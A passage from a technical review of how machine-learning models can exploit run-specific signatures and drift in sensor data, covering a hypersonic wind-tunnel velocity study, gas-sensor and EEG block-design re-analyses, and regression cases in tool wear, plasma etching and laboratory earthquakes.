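| Mean, filtered | 2.27 | 1.90 | 0.44 |
| 90th percentile, filtered | 5.97 | 3.70 | 1.04 |
| Largest, unfiltered | 13.6 | 93.9 | 4.00 |
| Largest, filtered | 8.51 | 7.25 | 1.59 |

After filtering, the mean error was 0.21% of the velocity in the Z runs and 0.19% in the NZ runs. The mean angle error was 8.25%. Before filtering, the mean velocity error was below 2.5 m/s in each constant Z run and between 2 and 6 m/s in the varying ones. Training and test errors were similar, which Smith and colleagues interpret as generalisation within each run rather than memorisation of the training windows. A run signature that lasts the whole run would also make the two errors similar.

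### Where the velocity label comes from

The tunnel has no velocity sensor. Its operators calculate the velocity from the Mach number, which they know from calibrating the nozzle, and the gas temperature. Treating the gas as ideal, the calculation is

*V* = *M* √(1.4 *R T*₀ / (1 + 0.2 *M*²))

where *M* is the Mach number, *R* is a constant that depends on the gas, and *T*₀ is the stagnation temperature, the temperature the gas would have if brought to rest. The result has a systematic uncertainty of about 7%. The average velocity in the Z runs was roughly 1,080 m/s, judging by the ratio of absolute to relative error, so 7% is about 76 m/s, more than 30 times the network's mean error. Smith and colleagues accordingly describe their errors as agreement with the facility's estimate, after low-pass filtering, and make no claim to know the true velocity that closely.

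At a fixed Mach number, the formula makes velocity proportional to the square root of the stagnation temperature. *Hypersonic Shock-Wave/Boundary-Layer Interaction on a Three-Dimensional Expansion-Compression Geometry* (Pandey, Casper and colleagues, 2026) gives the tunnel's range of stagnation temperatures at Mach 8 as 500 to 890 kelvin, which corresponds to velocities of about 980 to 1,310 m/s. Mach number has a smaller effect, since a Mach 8 flow is only about 5% faster than a Mach 5 flow in the same gas at the same stagnation temperature.

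Smith and colleagues describe their runs by Mach number and by a low, mid or high Reynolds number, but don't list temperatures. The Reynolds number measures a flow's momentum relative to its viscosity, and the boundary layer becomes turbulent sooner when this number is higher. Temperatures are available from an earlier campaign in the same tunnel, with a cone of the same length and angle. Casper, Beresh and colleagues report the first three columns below in *Simultaneous Pressure Measurements and High-Speed Schlieren Imaging of Disturbances*, and the last is calculated from the formula.

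| Mach number | Reynolds number per metre (millions) | Stagnation temperature (K) | Velocity (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.95 | 4.39 | 528 | 939 |
| 4.96 | 8.98 | 436 | 853 |
| 4.96 | 9.75 | 447 | 864 |
| 7.80 | 3.62 | 831 | 1,263 |
| 7.84 | 7.08 | 610 | 1,083 |
| 7.87 | 9.74 | 611 | 1,084 |

### What a run-mean baseline would score

On a constant run, the run-mean baseline's error is just the difference between the velocity in the middle of the run and the average over the run's training parts. For this error to reach 2.5 m/s, the velocity would have to shift by about 0.2% in a run meant to be steady. The baseline would therefore probably match the network on the four constant Z runs and might beat it. If those runs had the velocities that the table lists for their Mach and Reynolds descriptions, even an error of 2.5 m/s would give an R² of 0.9997. The same reasoning applies to velocity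 in all nine NZ runs.

The baseline also does surprisingly well on runs where the velocity varies, because the test block is in the middle of the run. Suppose the velocity rises evenly by 100 m/s over the run. In the middle tenth, it stays within 5 m/s of the run's average, so the baseline's mean error is 2.5 m/s. The network's mean error on such runs is 2 to 6 m/s, although the comparison depends on how much the velocity actually changed.

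However, the network did more than return run averages. Smith and colleagues plot its estimates over time, and on the varying runs these follow the changing reference velocity, with added noise. A shortcut could produce this behaviour only by using a nuisance variable that changes during the run.

### Interpolating across the missing middle

Steady drift would be enough, because a model could learn from the two outer parts of a run which amount of drift goes with which velocity. The drift in the middle would lie between the amounts in those outer parts. If velocity and drift both changed at a constant rate, a straight line across the gap would give the missing velocities exactly.

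Smith and colleagues also enlarged the test block from 10% to 50% of each run in steps of 10%, retraining the network five times at each size. The error did not rise systematically on the constant Z runs. On the varying runs, it rose slightly for Z-4 and Z-7 and substantially for Z-5, where the velocity changed faster. Their explanation is that a larger test block removes more of a varying run's intermediate velocities from the training data, while a constant run has the same velocity throughout. They found the same contrast between constant and varying angles.

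The shortcuts would also produce this pattern. On a constant run, the baseline's error stays near zero whatever the size of the block. On the run that rises evenly by 100 m/s, the error grows from 2.5 to 12.5 m/s as the block grows from 10% to 50%. Interpolation by drift also gets worse with a larger block if the velocity follows a curve. If the 100 m/s rise is quadratic in time, with a rate of change that starts at zero, a straight line across the gap has a mean error of 0.17 m/s for the 10% block and 4.2 m/s for the 50% block, because the error is proportional to the square of the gap's length. Enlarging the block therefore tests how far a model can interpolate within a run, but the results fit both a physical mapping and a shortcut.

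### Evidence for a physical mapping

The angle-of-attack results are better evidence that the network used the flow. In the six runs with varying angles, the average angle would be near zero if the cone spent equal time at positive and negative angles. A run-mean baseline would then be wrong by 3° to 6° as the cone moved from 6° to 3°, a movement that Smith and colleagues say was absent from the training data. The network followed this movement well at Mach 8 and less well at Mach 5. It could not have done so by recognizing the run alone, though run recognition could explain the lower errors in the three runs held at 9°.

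Elapsed time is harder to rule out. The same angles are listed for all six runs, and if the cone moved through them on the same schedule each time, the network could work out the angle from a precise enough drift. But the angle reverses direction during a run, so the network would need a complicated rule to do this, whereas tilting the cone directly changes the flow over the row of tiles. It is more plausible that the network used the flow to estimate the angle. It could still have used the run signature to estimate velocity, since a network can use different information for different outputs.

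The array could also measure velocity physically, by timing disturbances in the boundary layer as they travel along the cone from tile to tile. Casper and colleagues took the speed of these disturbances to be 0.8 times that of the gas just outside the layer. At about 870 m/s, a disturbance would pass the whole cone in 0.6 milliseconds, or roughly 150 sampling intervals. An error of 0.21% corresponds to about a third of one interval over that distance. Averaging many disturbances could in principle achieve this precision, but the tiles sense them only through the steel wall, which also carries its own vibrations.

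### Temperature and Reynolds number as possible shortcuts

At a fixed Mach number, gas temperature determines velocity, so anything in the signals that reveals the temperature also reveals the label. At 610 kelvin, a one-kelvin change in temperature changes the velocity by about 0.9 m/s, so the mean error of 2.27 m/s corresponds to a temperature error of only 2.6 kelvin.

The tiles may also respond to temperature. Hooker (1998), in *Properties of PZT-Based Piezoelectric Ceramics Between -150 and 250°C*, measured three common sensor ceramics and found that the dielectric constant rose steadily with temperature in two of them and peaked at 180 °C in the third. The voltage that a given stress produces depends partly on this constant, so a warmer tile can give a different signal for the same vibration. Applying this to the Sandia runs is an inference, because Smith and colleagues do not name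 their ceramic or report tile temperatures. With a typical thermal diffusivity for stainless steel of 4 square millimetres per second, heat needs about 40 seconds to cross the 12.7-millimetre wall. The tiles would therefore warm only a little during a 16-second recording, but a cone still warm from one run could begin the next at a different temperature.

The Reynolds number is a stronger candidate, because it changes the vibration. At Mach 5, Casper and colleagues saw a smooth boundary layer over most of the cone at a Reynolds number of 4.39 million per metre and intermittent turbulent spots at 9.75 million. An accelerometer inside the cone's base registered separate bursts of vibration when the boundary layer was mostly smooth and continuous vibration at higher Reynolds numbers. In their tests, the low-Reynolds-number flow was also the fastest at each Mach number, by at least 75 m/s at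 Mach 5 and about 180 m/s at Mach 8. If the 2026 runs followed the same pattern, a network could detect the state of the boundary layer and output the velocity associated with it.

This shortcut would also work on the varying runs, where Smith and colleagues describe the Reynolds number as moving from high to mid or from mid to low. It would fail in flight, where air density changes with altitude, so the same velocity can occur at very different Reynolds numbers. The tunnel can partly separate Reynolds number from velocity. In the earlier campaign, the two faster-transitioning Mach 8 flows differed by 38% in Reynolds number at almost the same velocity, because the operators raised the pressure without changing the temperature.

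### Tests the existing runs would allow

Smith and colleagues call it an open question whether the network is robust to differences between runs in Reynolds number, pressure, temperature, density and other factors, or is "partially leveraging run-specific signatures correlated with velocity and AoA" (angle of attack). For future work, they propose training on some runs and testing on held-out tunnel conditions. They also propose domain randomisation, which artificially varies nuisance variables during training.

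A first version of that test could use the existing wind-tunnel data. Holding out each run in turn would mean training 16 models, fewer than the 25 trained for the Z runs alone in the block-size study. Two pairs of runs have matching descriptions, so one run of each pair can stay in the training data while the other is used for testing.

| Held-out run | Closest runs left for training | Main differences from those runs |
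|---|---|---|
| Z-1 | Z-3 (Mach 8, low Reynolds number, 0°) | No described difference |
| NZ-1 | NZ-2 (Mach 8, mid Reynolds number, same angles) | No described difference |
| Z-6 | Z-7, which ends at low Reynolds number (both Mach 5, 0°) | Steady instead of changing flow |
| NZ-7 | NZ-6 and NZ-8 (Mach 5, same angles) | Reynolds number between theirs |
| NZ-4 | NZ-5 (Mach 8, 9°) | Low instead of high Reynolds number |

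Swapping the roles within the first two pairs gives four tests on new runs under familiar conditions. Smith and colleagues also say that each of the 16 runs had distinct conditions, so runs with matching descriptions may still have differed in temperature or pressure, which the tunnel's records would show. If the records confirm a close match, a large error on Z-1 after training on Z-3 would point to a signature specific to the run, such as leftover electrical interference.

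A small error would be less informative. A network that misidentified Z-1 as Z-3 would return the velocity of Z-3, which would be within 2.5 m/s of the right answer if the runs' stagnation temperatures differed by less than about 3 kelvin. The matched pairs can therefore reveal dependence on the individual run, but not whether the network relies on the Reynolds number, because both runs in a pair have nearly the same one.

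Tests on new conditions could do that, but the available runs are not well suited to it. NZ-7 has neighbours on both sides, but its velocity may be almost the same as NZ-8's, as happened with two Mach 8 flows in the earlier campaign. NZ-4 is probably the fastest NZ run, so testing on it would require the network to extrapolate, and even a network that had learned the right physical relation might fail to do so.

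### A later test on a pipe

The closest later work, by two of the same researchers, is *Piezoelectric tiles for passive flow rate monitoring across a surface* (Swift and El-Kady, 2026). They tested on separate recordings, but did not retest the cone or use a neural network. They glued a tile to an acrylic pipe, drew air through it with a fan and made three 300-second recordings, each covering the fan's full range of speeds down and back up. For each recording, they fitted an exponential curve relating air velocity to vibration power, both averaged over ten seconds.

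Each curve had a root mean square error of 0.07 to 0.10 m/s on its own recording and 0.11 to 0.18 m/s on the other two. The average error rose by 78%, from 0.087 to 0.154 m/s. The relation between vibration and flow therefore carried over to new recordings on the same apparatus, but even a simple curve with one input clearly lost accuracy. The 0.087 m/s average is a training error, so the increase combines ordinary overfitting with differences between recordings.

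An early version of the set-up had a possible shortcut. The fan passed vibrations to the pipe through solid contact, and these could have indicated the fan's speed independently of the airflow. To prevent this, Swift and El-Kady moved the fan to a separate table and left a small air gap. They also warn that their method assumes a fluid with constant properties and may give spurious results if density or viscosity changes. In the hypersonic tunnel, both change whenever the operators alter the gas temperature to reach a new velocity.

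## Re-analyses of datasets recorded in time-ordered blocks

Smith and colleagues left open whether their network used run signatures. In two other fields, researchers have re-analyzed published recordings to test whether the order of recording revealed the class. One dataset comes from gas sensors in a wind tunnel and the other from electrodes on the human scalp. In both, the experimenters recorded one class at a time, so each class had its own time period and its own sensor state. A batch of gas recordings or a block of images corresponds to a run, because the samples in it share a signature. The models were classifiers, so the results do not apply directly to regression.

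### Gas sensors that revealed the gas before its release

In 2013 Vergara and colleagues released a dataset that became a standard benchmark for electronic noses. It holds 18,000 recordings made over 16 months with 72 metal-oxide sensors. The electrical resistance of these sensors changes when a gas reacts with their surface. The experimenters recorded ten gases at six positions in a wind tunnel, with three wind speeds and five sensor voltages, and repeated each combination 20 times. Each recording lasted 260 seconds, and gas flowed from second 20 to second 200. A fan cleared the tunnel for two minutes before and after each recording.

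Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2021), in *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations*, read the time of each recording from its file name. They found that the experimenters had recorded the gases in batches, often several weeks apart, and had never alternated gases from one recording to the next. The dataset's original description mentions "a random order", which readers could take to include the order of the gases. Jordi Fonollosa, who helped create the dataset, co-authored the re-analysis.

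Batches matter because metal-oxide sensors drift, partly because gases from earlier recordings stick to their surface. In this dataset, the average resistance before gas release jumped between recording sessions and changed within some of them. The drift was largest near the centre line of the tunnel, where the gas was most concentrated, so exposure to gas may have caused part of it. If so, there is a second way to identify the gas from its batch, because most recordings followed another with the same gas and any residue on the sensors would indicate which gas that was.

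To measure how well the gas could be identified from drift alone, Dennler and colleagues trained a separate linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes with flat boundaries, on each 0.1-second window of the recordings. With position, wind speed and voltage fixed, they had 20 recordings per gas from seven usable sensors, and they trained on a random 80% of the recordings. The classifier for the first 0.1 seconds, 20 seconds before the gas arrived, was correct on 94.3% of the test recordings, compared with 10% expected from guessing.

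### What offset subtraction leaves behind

The usual correction for drift in such sensors is to subtract each recording's starting value. Dennler and colleagues subtracted the average of the first 0.1 seconds, which by design brought accuracy in that window to chance. But by second 5, accuracy was clearly above chance again. It reached about 80% at second 35 and jumped to nearly 100% at second 40, by which time the gas had probably reached the sensors.

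Subtraction removes only what stays constant during a recording. Suppose that before the gas arrives, a sensor's reading at time *t* is

*a* + *bt*

where *a* is the starting offset and *b* the rate of drift, and both differ between batches. Subtracting the starting value removes *a* and leaves *bt*. If the reading rises by 1 ohm per second in one batch and by 2 in another, the corrected readings are equal at the start, 5 ohms apart after 5 seconds and 20 ohms apart when the gas is released. The gap grows with time, as the accuracy did. Dennler and colleagues likewise attribute the result to short-term drift, whose pattern changed over the months. A loss of sensitivity also survives the correction. A sensor that has lost a tenth of its sensitivity responds a tenth less to the gas, whatever its starting value.

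They then looked for the part of the dataset least affected by drift. They kept three gases recorded close together in time (methanol, ethylene and butanol), left out the sensor that drifted most, and chose a sensor board with less drift.

| Part of the recording | Ten gases, raw | Ten gases, offset subtracted | Three gases, raw | Three gases, offset subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 0.1 seconds | 94.3% | Chance (10%) | About 75% | Chance (33.3%) |
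| Second 5 to gas release | Slightly higher | Clearly above chance | About 75% | Slightly above chance |
| After the gas arrives | 100% | Nearly 100% | Barely higher | Rises slowly to just over 60% |

Only the last column looks like the result of a sound experiment, with accuracy near chance before the gas was released and higher afterwards. With the raw signal from the same three gases, the classifier's accuracy barely changed when the gas arrived.

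The drop from nearly 100% to about 60% is only a rough measure of how much the shortcut contributed. Choosing among three gases should be easier than choosing among ten, which makes the drop more striking. But the selected board stood to one side of the gas plume and probably received less gas, so a weaker true signal may explain part of the drop. The 60% figure also has a standard error of roughly six percentage points because the subset contains only 60 recordings.

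Dennler and colleagues found at least 17 publications that had used the dataset to benchmark gas classifiers, and consider it very likely that these overestimate accuracy. Two of the publications had already reported that accuracy was exceptionally high on this dataset compared with others. Studies that used the recordings to estimate the distance to a gas source are less vulnerable because they rely on rapid fluctuations caused by turbulence, which depend little on the gas's identity.

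### Brain recordings with one class per block

The second case led to an open dispute. Electroencephalography (EEG) records small voltages from electrodes on the scalp. In 2017 Spampinato and colleagues trained a neural network to tell from EEG which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at. Six people each saw 50 images of every kind. All 50 images of one kind appeared in a single 25-second block, for half a second each, followed by ten seconds of blank screen. The researchers divided the images 80:10:10 into training, validation and test sets, so every test sample came from a block that also supplied training samples. The network was right 82.9% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

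Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, ran the published code on the published data and got 93.7% accuracy. Accuracy was still 92.9% when the network received only a single millisecond of signal from a random moment in each half-second. The brain takes hundreds of milliseconds to recognise an object, so this suggests that the network used something that hardly changed during a block. When they tested the network on a person whose recordings were not used in training, accuracy fell to 2.7%. That drop is ambiguous because EEG differs so much between people that even a network that recognised true responses to the images might fail on a new person.

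They therefore made new recordings of one volunteer, who saw the same 2,000 images once in blocks and once in shuffled order. They also gave the shuffled recording a second set of labels, assigning one arbitrary label to each stretch of 50 images even though those images came from many classes. The table gives the accuracy of two of their classifiers with and without a filter that keeps only frequencies from 14 to 71 hertz, which removes slow changes in voltage.

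| Recording and labels | Convolutional network, unfiltered | Convolutional network, filtered | Linear classifier, unfiltered | Linear classifier, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class per block, true labels | 85.9% | 60.5% | 100% | 4.5% |
| Shuffled images, true labels | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| Shuffled images, one arbitrary label per block | 95.4% | 47.7% | 100% | 2.7% |

As long as the label stayed the same throughout a block, the classifiers did about as well when it was unrelated to the images as when it matched them. The convolutional network still worked after filtering, but the linear classifier did not. Removing slow voltage changes from the 2017 recordings and retraining the original network cut its accuracy from about 93% to 30–32%.

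The journal version, *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, extended the recordings to six volunteers and found the same broad pattern. One volunteer did the block experiment three times, twice with the classes in the same order and once in a different order. Classifiers trained on one recording and tested on another with the same order lost much of their accuracy but, without filtering, stayed above chance. When the order differed, accuracy fell to chance. Testing on a held-out run therefore did not reveal the whole shortcut when both runs followed the same schedule. The force sensor in the earlier tool-wear example would cause the same problem because it starts every run cold.

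### The original group's reply

Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2020), in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification*, accept part of the criticism. They had inadvertently used unfiltered data in 2017, and slow drift had inflated the result. But they maintain that drift explains little of the performance that remains after proper filtering. On data limited to 55 to 95 hertz, the 2017 network scored 21.8% and their newer network, EEG-ChannelNet, scored 48.8%. They consider it unlikely that such fast activity carries a signature lasting a whole block.

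They tested this on the blank screens between blocks. A network that recognised the time of recording should assign a blank to the class shown just before or after it. Depending on the network and the filter, this happened for 3.8% to 9.1% of the blank segments, compared with 5% by chance. They also recorded their own shuffled experiment and labelled the data by block. The next table compares the two groups' results, all for signals of about 14 to 70 hertz.

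| Data, network and analysis | One class per block, true labels | Shuffled images, block labels |
|---|---|---|
| Critics' data and network, each person separately | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| Original group's data, critics' network, each person separately | 33.5% | 19.6% |
| Original group's data, EEG-ChannelNet, all people together | 40.5% | 15.8% |

The block signature alone was enough to match the score obtained with true labels in the critics' data, but it fell well short in the original group's data. Palazzo and colleagues blame the critics' procedure for this difference. The critics' sessions lasted 23 minutes without a reported break, against about four minutes in 2017, so the volunteers may have stopped paying attention, and the signal had more time to drift. They also argue that shuffling images every half-second makes the brain's responses overlap and hides the categories from the viewer.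 This would explain why true labels gave chance accuracy in their own shuffled recording too.

The blank-screen test is good evidence against a signature that changes smoothly from one block to the next and persists when the images stop. It is weaker evidence against other signatures, because the blanks differ from the training data in stimulus as well as time. A network trained only on responses to images might misclassify a blank just because no image was shown.

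Models may also be able to use the shortcut to some extent on the shuffled recordings. Palazzo and colleagues estimate the inflation at less than ten percentage points, which holds for the four networks in their main analysis. But when each person was analysed separately with the critics' network, accuracy on the block labels was 17.1 points above the chance level that Palazzo and colleagues use. Across experiments, they find that this excess rises with session length, from 4.4 points at four minutes to 50.3 at 23 minutes. However, length is only one possible cause, because the shorter sessions came from their laboratory and the longer ones from the critics', and the four-minute figure comes from blank screens.

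They also argue that training on all six people together, as in 2017, protects against drift, because drift follows a different course in each person. Their own data cast doubt on this. In one experiment, they deliberately filtered the signals along the wrong dimension to create a strong artificial pattern over time. On the block recordings, pooling the people then lowered the score of the critics' network from 66.8% to 8.7% but raised that of EEG-ChannelNet from 80.3% to 91.6%. Pooling therefore did not protect EEG-ChannelNet, the network with the best score on the real data. A sufficiently flexible network can learn each person's block signatures separately.

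### Larger recordings and watermelons

Two later studies addressed the dispute. *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (2021), by Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues in the critics' group, tested whether the shuffled experiments had failed because they had too little data. One volunteer viewed 40,000 images in shuffled order over ten sessions, giving 20 times as many samples per class as before. Each image stayed on screen for two seconds, followed by a one-second blank, so responses had less chance to overlap. The averaged signal showed a clear response to the images in all 100 recordings, which is evidence that the volunteer was watching.

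The best of eight classifiers reached 7.0% accuracy over the 40 classes. The 2017 network scored 2.2% and EEG-ChannelNet 2.5%, no better than guessing. More data would probably not have helped, since accuracy stopped rising once about half of the dataset was used. These results resolve the objection about overlapping responses but only partly resolve the one about attention, because each recording still lasted 20 minutes. They also do not rule out that people respond more distinctly to a class when they see 50 examples in a row.

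For *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) fitted electrode caps to ten watermelons to obtain recordings without brain activity. They recorded each watermelon for more than an hour and divided the recordings into 40 labelled blocks with the timing of the 2017 experiment. A simple convolutional network identified the label 88.8% of the time. The same procedure was 69.8% accurate on recordings of people who were listening to speech and had seen none of the images.

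Because each of the 40 classes has only one block, holding out a block also removes its class from training. Xu and colleagues therefore imitated the layouts of two other published EEG experiments in which several blocks share a label, one on emotions and one on which speaker a listener attends to. Holding out whole blocks reduced accuracy on the watermelon recordings from 88.7% to 24.7% in the emotion layout, where chance is 25%, and from 82.7% to 50.0% in the listening layout, where chance is 50%.

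They also dispute that filtering solves the problem, because they reached high accuracy in every frequency band they tried. Like offset subtraction, filtering removes one form of the signature and leaves others. A filter that keeps only 55 to 95 hertz removes slow changes in the voltage itself but preserves slow changes in the strength of oscillations within that band. Xu and colleagues cite earlier findings that the strength of some brain rhythms stays correlated for several hundred seconds, much longer than a 25-second block.

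This undermines the original group's argument that fast activity cannot carry a lasting signature. It does not show how strong the signature was in the 2017 recordings, which were made with different equipment in much shorter sessions.

Both sides now agree that drift inflated the 2017 result, but they still disagree about the roughly 50% accuracy that remains after filtering. The critics' case is stronger, because none of the shuffled experiments described here came close to that figure, and recordings without any response to images exceeded it. But the 2017 dataset cannot show which side is right, since each person saw each class in only one block. Palazzo and colleagues say that both groups' experiments were small and that the question needs further study. An experiment that met both sides' objections would show every class in several short blocks, in a different order each time, and hold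 out whole blocks for testing.

### The same problem with a continuous target

If Vergara and colleagues had varied the concentration of one gas from batch to batch, a regression model could have learned to predict the concentration from the sensors' starting values. A linear fit on seven sensors would explain on average 7/9 (78%) of the variation between ten batches, according to the formula from the theory section, even if the concentrations came in random order. The fit would do about as well on other recordings from the same batches, as long as the starting values stayed stable within each batch.

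Recordings from watermelons provide some direct evidence that using a continuous output does not prevent shortcut learning. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a network to output a list of numbers describing the image paired with each recording, then looked for the image whose description was closest to the output. They found the right image 81.4% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance. Images of the same class have similar descriptions, so a network could do well by returning the average description for the block, just as the run-mean baseline does.

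When Xu and colleagues left six randomly chosen blocks out of training, the network assigned 79% of the watermelon samples from those blocks to a block recorded just before or just after. These assignments all count as errors in classification, but in regression the same confusion would produce only a small error if the neighbouring block had nearly the same target.

Suppose an engineer makes ten runs, raising the flow speed from 5 to 50 metres per second in steps of 5, and holds out each run in turn. A model that uses only the time of recording, and predicts the speed of a neighbouring run, is wrong by 5 metres per second every time. Its R² is still 0.88, although its accuracy would be zero if each speed were treated as a class. A held-out-run test can therefore miss a shortcut based on time if the target rises or falls steadily over the campaign. Randomising the order of the runs prevents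 this.

Unlike the class labels in these datasets, a continuous target can vary within a run as well as between runs. Errors measured within each run can then reveal that a model has learned only to identify the run, unless drift during the run correlates with the target.

### Whether the published models used the signature

The gas re-analysis shows that the gas could be identified from the sensor signal before any was released, but not that any of the 17 published classifiers relied on this. Once the gas had arrived, the signal contained both the drift and the response to the gas, and a classifier with near-perfect accuracy could have used either or both. To find out, someone would have to test each published model on signal from before the release or on gases recorded in a different order.

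Li and colleagues retrained the 2017 EEG network on the same recordings with the slow voltage changes removed, and it lost about two-thirds of its accuracy. Most of its score therefore depended on those changes, and the original group agrees that drift was responsible. There is no comparable result for EEG-ChannelNet's 48.8%. A network can exceed that score on the watermelon recordings, which contain no brain activity, but this doesn't prove that EEG-ChannelNet reached it in the same way.

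## Comparisons of within-run and held-out-run accuracy

One way to look for reliance on run signatures is to compare the accuracy of the same kind of model on runs that also supplied training data and on runs that did not. The gap ranges from almost nothing for a regression model of tool wear to nearly all of the accuracy above chance for a classifier of bearing faults.

### Tool wear in turning

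In turning, a lathe spins a metal workpiece against a cutting tool, which leaves a fine spiral groove on the surface. The groove takes the shape of the tool's edge, so it changes as the edge wears. Müller, Berndt and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Tool Wear on the Surface Texture in Turning*, used this change to estimate wear from the finished surface. They wore out twelve tools of the same type on the same steel, at the same cutting speed, feed and depth. At nine evenly spaced points in each tool's life, they measured the wear under a microscope and traced the machined surface three times with a fine stylus. Each tool is one run, so the 324 surface profiles come from twelve runs.

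Their simplest model is a straight line with one input, the steepest slope in each groove, averaged over the profile. They trained it on eleven tools, tested it on the twelfth and repeated this until each tool had been held out once. R² was 0.82 for the area of the crater that forms on the tool's upper face, 0.83 for the width of the worn strip on its side and 0.89 for cutting time. Three models with more inputs scored between 0.81 and 0.93. One of them, XGBoost, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees and can fit curved relationships, but it did no better than the linear models.

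Müller and colleagues argue against splitting the profiles at random and report no score for such a split. The three profiles from each point in a tool's life are near-copies with the same wear value. If a random 80% of the profiles were used for training, about 96% of the test profiles would have at least one near-copy in the training set, and a flexible model could memorise that copy's wear value. The straight line has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot do this. Its R² on a random split would be close to its training R², which was at most 0.013 higher than its R² on held-out tools.

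The gap is small partly because recognising the tool would not help. Every tool passes through the same nine cutting times, so the run-mean baseline has an R² of exactly zero for cutting time. The input also has a known physical cause. Müller and colleagues found that the shape of the average groove differed from microscope scans of the cutting edges by only 0.5 micrometres on average, and they traced the steeper slope to a notch that wears into the edge. Another influence that changed the same way over every tool's life could also pass their test, but the match between groove and edge makes that an unlikely explanation for the accuracy.

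They also searched more than 920,000 other measures of the surface for any that would improve the estimates. With all twelve tools in the analysis, three variants of one height measure seemed to add information about the crater, but adding them to the model lowered R² on held-out tools by 0.017. With so many candidates and only twelve tools, some will match the wear by chance.

### Etched silicon wafers

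Kenney, Riggs and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning Regression of VLSI Plasma Etch Metrology*, trained neural networks on 14 runs, each of which etched one silicon wafer in a plasma reactor. One network estimated the depth of the etched trenches from the reactor's sensor data, and another estimated the thickness of the protective mask left on the surface. Each network had a hidden layer of 4,032 units. Engineers had measured five or six images of each wafer, and all images of the same wafer shared the same sensor data. Kenney and colleagues kept each wafer's images together because a random split would have put identical inputs in the training and test sets.

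They held out each of twelve wafers in turn and kept two more for a final test. The mean error in trench depth was 3.6 nanometres over the twelve wafers but 13.7 and 13.9 nanometres on the final two. For the mask, the mean error was 1.4 nanometres over the twelve, and 2.7 and 0.4 nanometres on the final two.

Unfamiliar wafers alone don't explain the fourfold increase in error for trench depth. One of the final two wafers came from a new supplier lot, and the engineers etched it after cleaning the reactor. The error was just as large for the second, which was one of eight wafers etched consecutively, even though the other seven were all available for training.

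The held-out error in the twelve-wafer test was probably too low. The mean squared error for trench depth averaged 200 square nanometres on the training wafers and only 18 on the held-out ones, although held-out error is normally higher. On the final wafers it was 191 and 195, close to the training error. Kenney and colleagues had used the held-out scores to decide when to stop training and to choose the network's settings. With a single held-out wafer, training can stop when the estimates happen to be close to that wafer's depth. Holding out whole runs therefore gives a reliable score only if the held-out runs are not used to make training decisions.

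### Laboratory earthquakes

In *Machine Learning Predicts Laboratory Earthquakes*, Rouet-Leduc, Hulbert and colleagues (2017) estimated the time until a laboratory fault's next slip. The fault consisted of two layers of granular material between steel blocks. As a machine pushed the central block at constant speed, stress built up until the block slipped, and then the cycle began again. A sensor recorded the sound of the grains. The researchers computed about 100 statistics for each window of sound and passed them to a random forest, which averages the estimates of many decision trees.

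They trained the forest on about 150 seconds of data containing roughly ten slips and tested it on the next 150 seconds of the same experiment. R² was 0.89, compared with 0.3 for a prediction based only on the regularity of the slips. This is a within-run split, but the usual shortcuts would not help much because the target runs through its whole range in every cycle. Neither the identity of the experiment nor a steady drift across cycles would help predict it.

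A clock that restarts at each slip would help a great deal. Suppose that cycles last *T* seconds on average, with a standard deviation of *s*, and that the clock predicts *T* minus the time since the last slip. Throughout each cycle, its error is the difference between that cycle's length and *T*, so its mean squared error is about *s*². The target falls evenly from about *T* to zero and has a variance of about *T*²/12. The clock's R² is therefore roughly

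1 − 12(*s*/*T*)²

Van Klaveren, Vasconcelos and Niemeijer (2020), in *Predicting laboratory earthquakes with machine learning*, repeated the analysis on data from the same experiment and found cycles of about 13 to 16 seconds. If cycle lengths were spread evenly over that range, a clock that restarts at each slip would have an R² of 0.96, higher than the original forest's 0.89 and the 0.81 that van Klaveren and colleagues obtained on their own test data. The baseline with an R² of 0.3 probably did not restart at each slip, so it is too weak to rule out that the forest was acting as a clock.

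A model can estimate the time since the last slip from any trace of that slip that fades with time. Van Klaveren and colleagues found such a trace in a second experiment, which sheared a ring of salt. The apparatus rang after each slip, and the ringing faded as the next slip approached. They removed the windows with ringing from one recording and trained a new forest. Its R² was 0.85, slightly lower than before, so the salt itself also emits useful information. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because removing the windows just after each slip also removes the longest times to failure.

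The glass beads in the original experiment produced no visible ringing, which favours a physical explanation there. Rouet-Leduc and colleagues also trained a random forest at one load and tested it at others, where the time between slips differed. A model that relied on the original cycle length would have made inaccurate predictions at the new loads. They report that accuracy held, which is their best evidence that the model did not simply track time through the cycle, but they give no scores.

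Van Klaveren and colleagues trained separate forests for salt and did not test the glass-bead forest on it. Direct transfer would probably be difficult, because the variance of the sound rose gradually through the whole cycle in glass beads, while short bursts late in the cycle were more informative in salt. The most useful statistic for salt was kurtosis, which increases when a window contains extreme values. The researchers did not build a model for a third recording, from quartz, which had no visible bursts before the slips, perhaps because the sensors were further from the sample.

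They also trained one forest on salt sheared at five speeds, and it predicted well at all of them. But every speed appeared in both training and test data. Each speed had its own cycle length, so the forest could have identified the speed and used the matching cycle length. Holding out one speed would have tested whether it did.

The table compares these results with the pipe-flow measurements by Swift and El-Kady from the wind-tunnel section.

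| Study and target | Runs | Score on runs used in training | Score on other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, width of worn strip | 12 tools | R² no more than 0.85 (training data) | R² 0.83 |
| Kenney and colleagues, trench depth | 14 wafers | Mean squared error 200 nm² (training data) | 191 and 195 nm² on the final two wafers |
| Swift and El-Kady, air velocity | 3 recordings | Error 0.087 m/s (training data) | Error 0.154 m/s |
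| Rouet-Leduc and colleagues, time to next slip | 1 experiment for the main test | R² 0.89 (later slips) | Accuracy held at other loads, no score given |
| Van Klaveren and colleagues, time to next slip in glass beads | 1 experiment | R² 0.81 (later slips) | Not tested |

### Bearing faults

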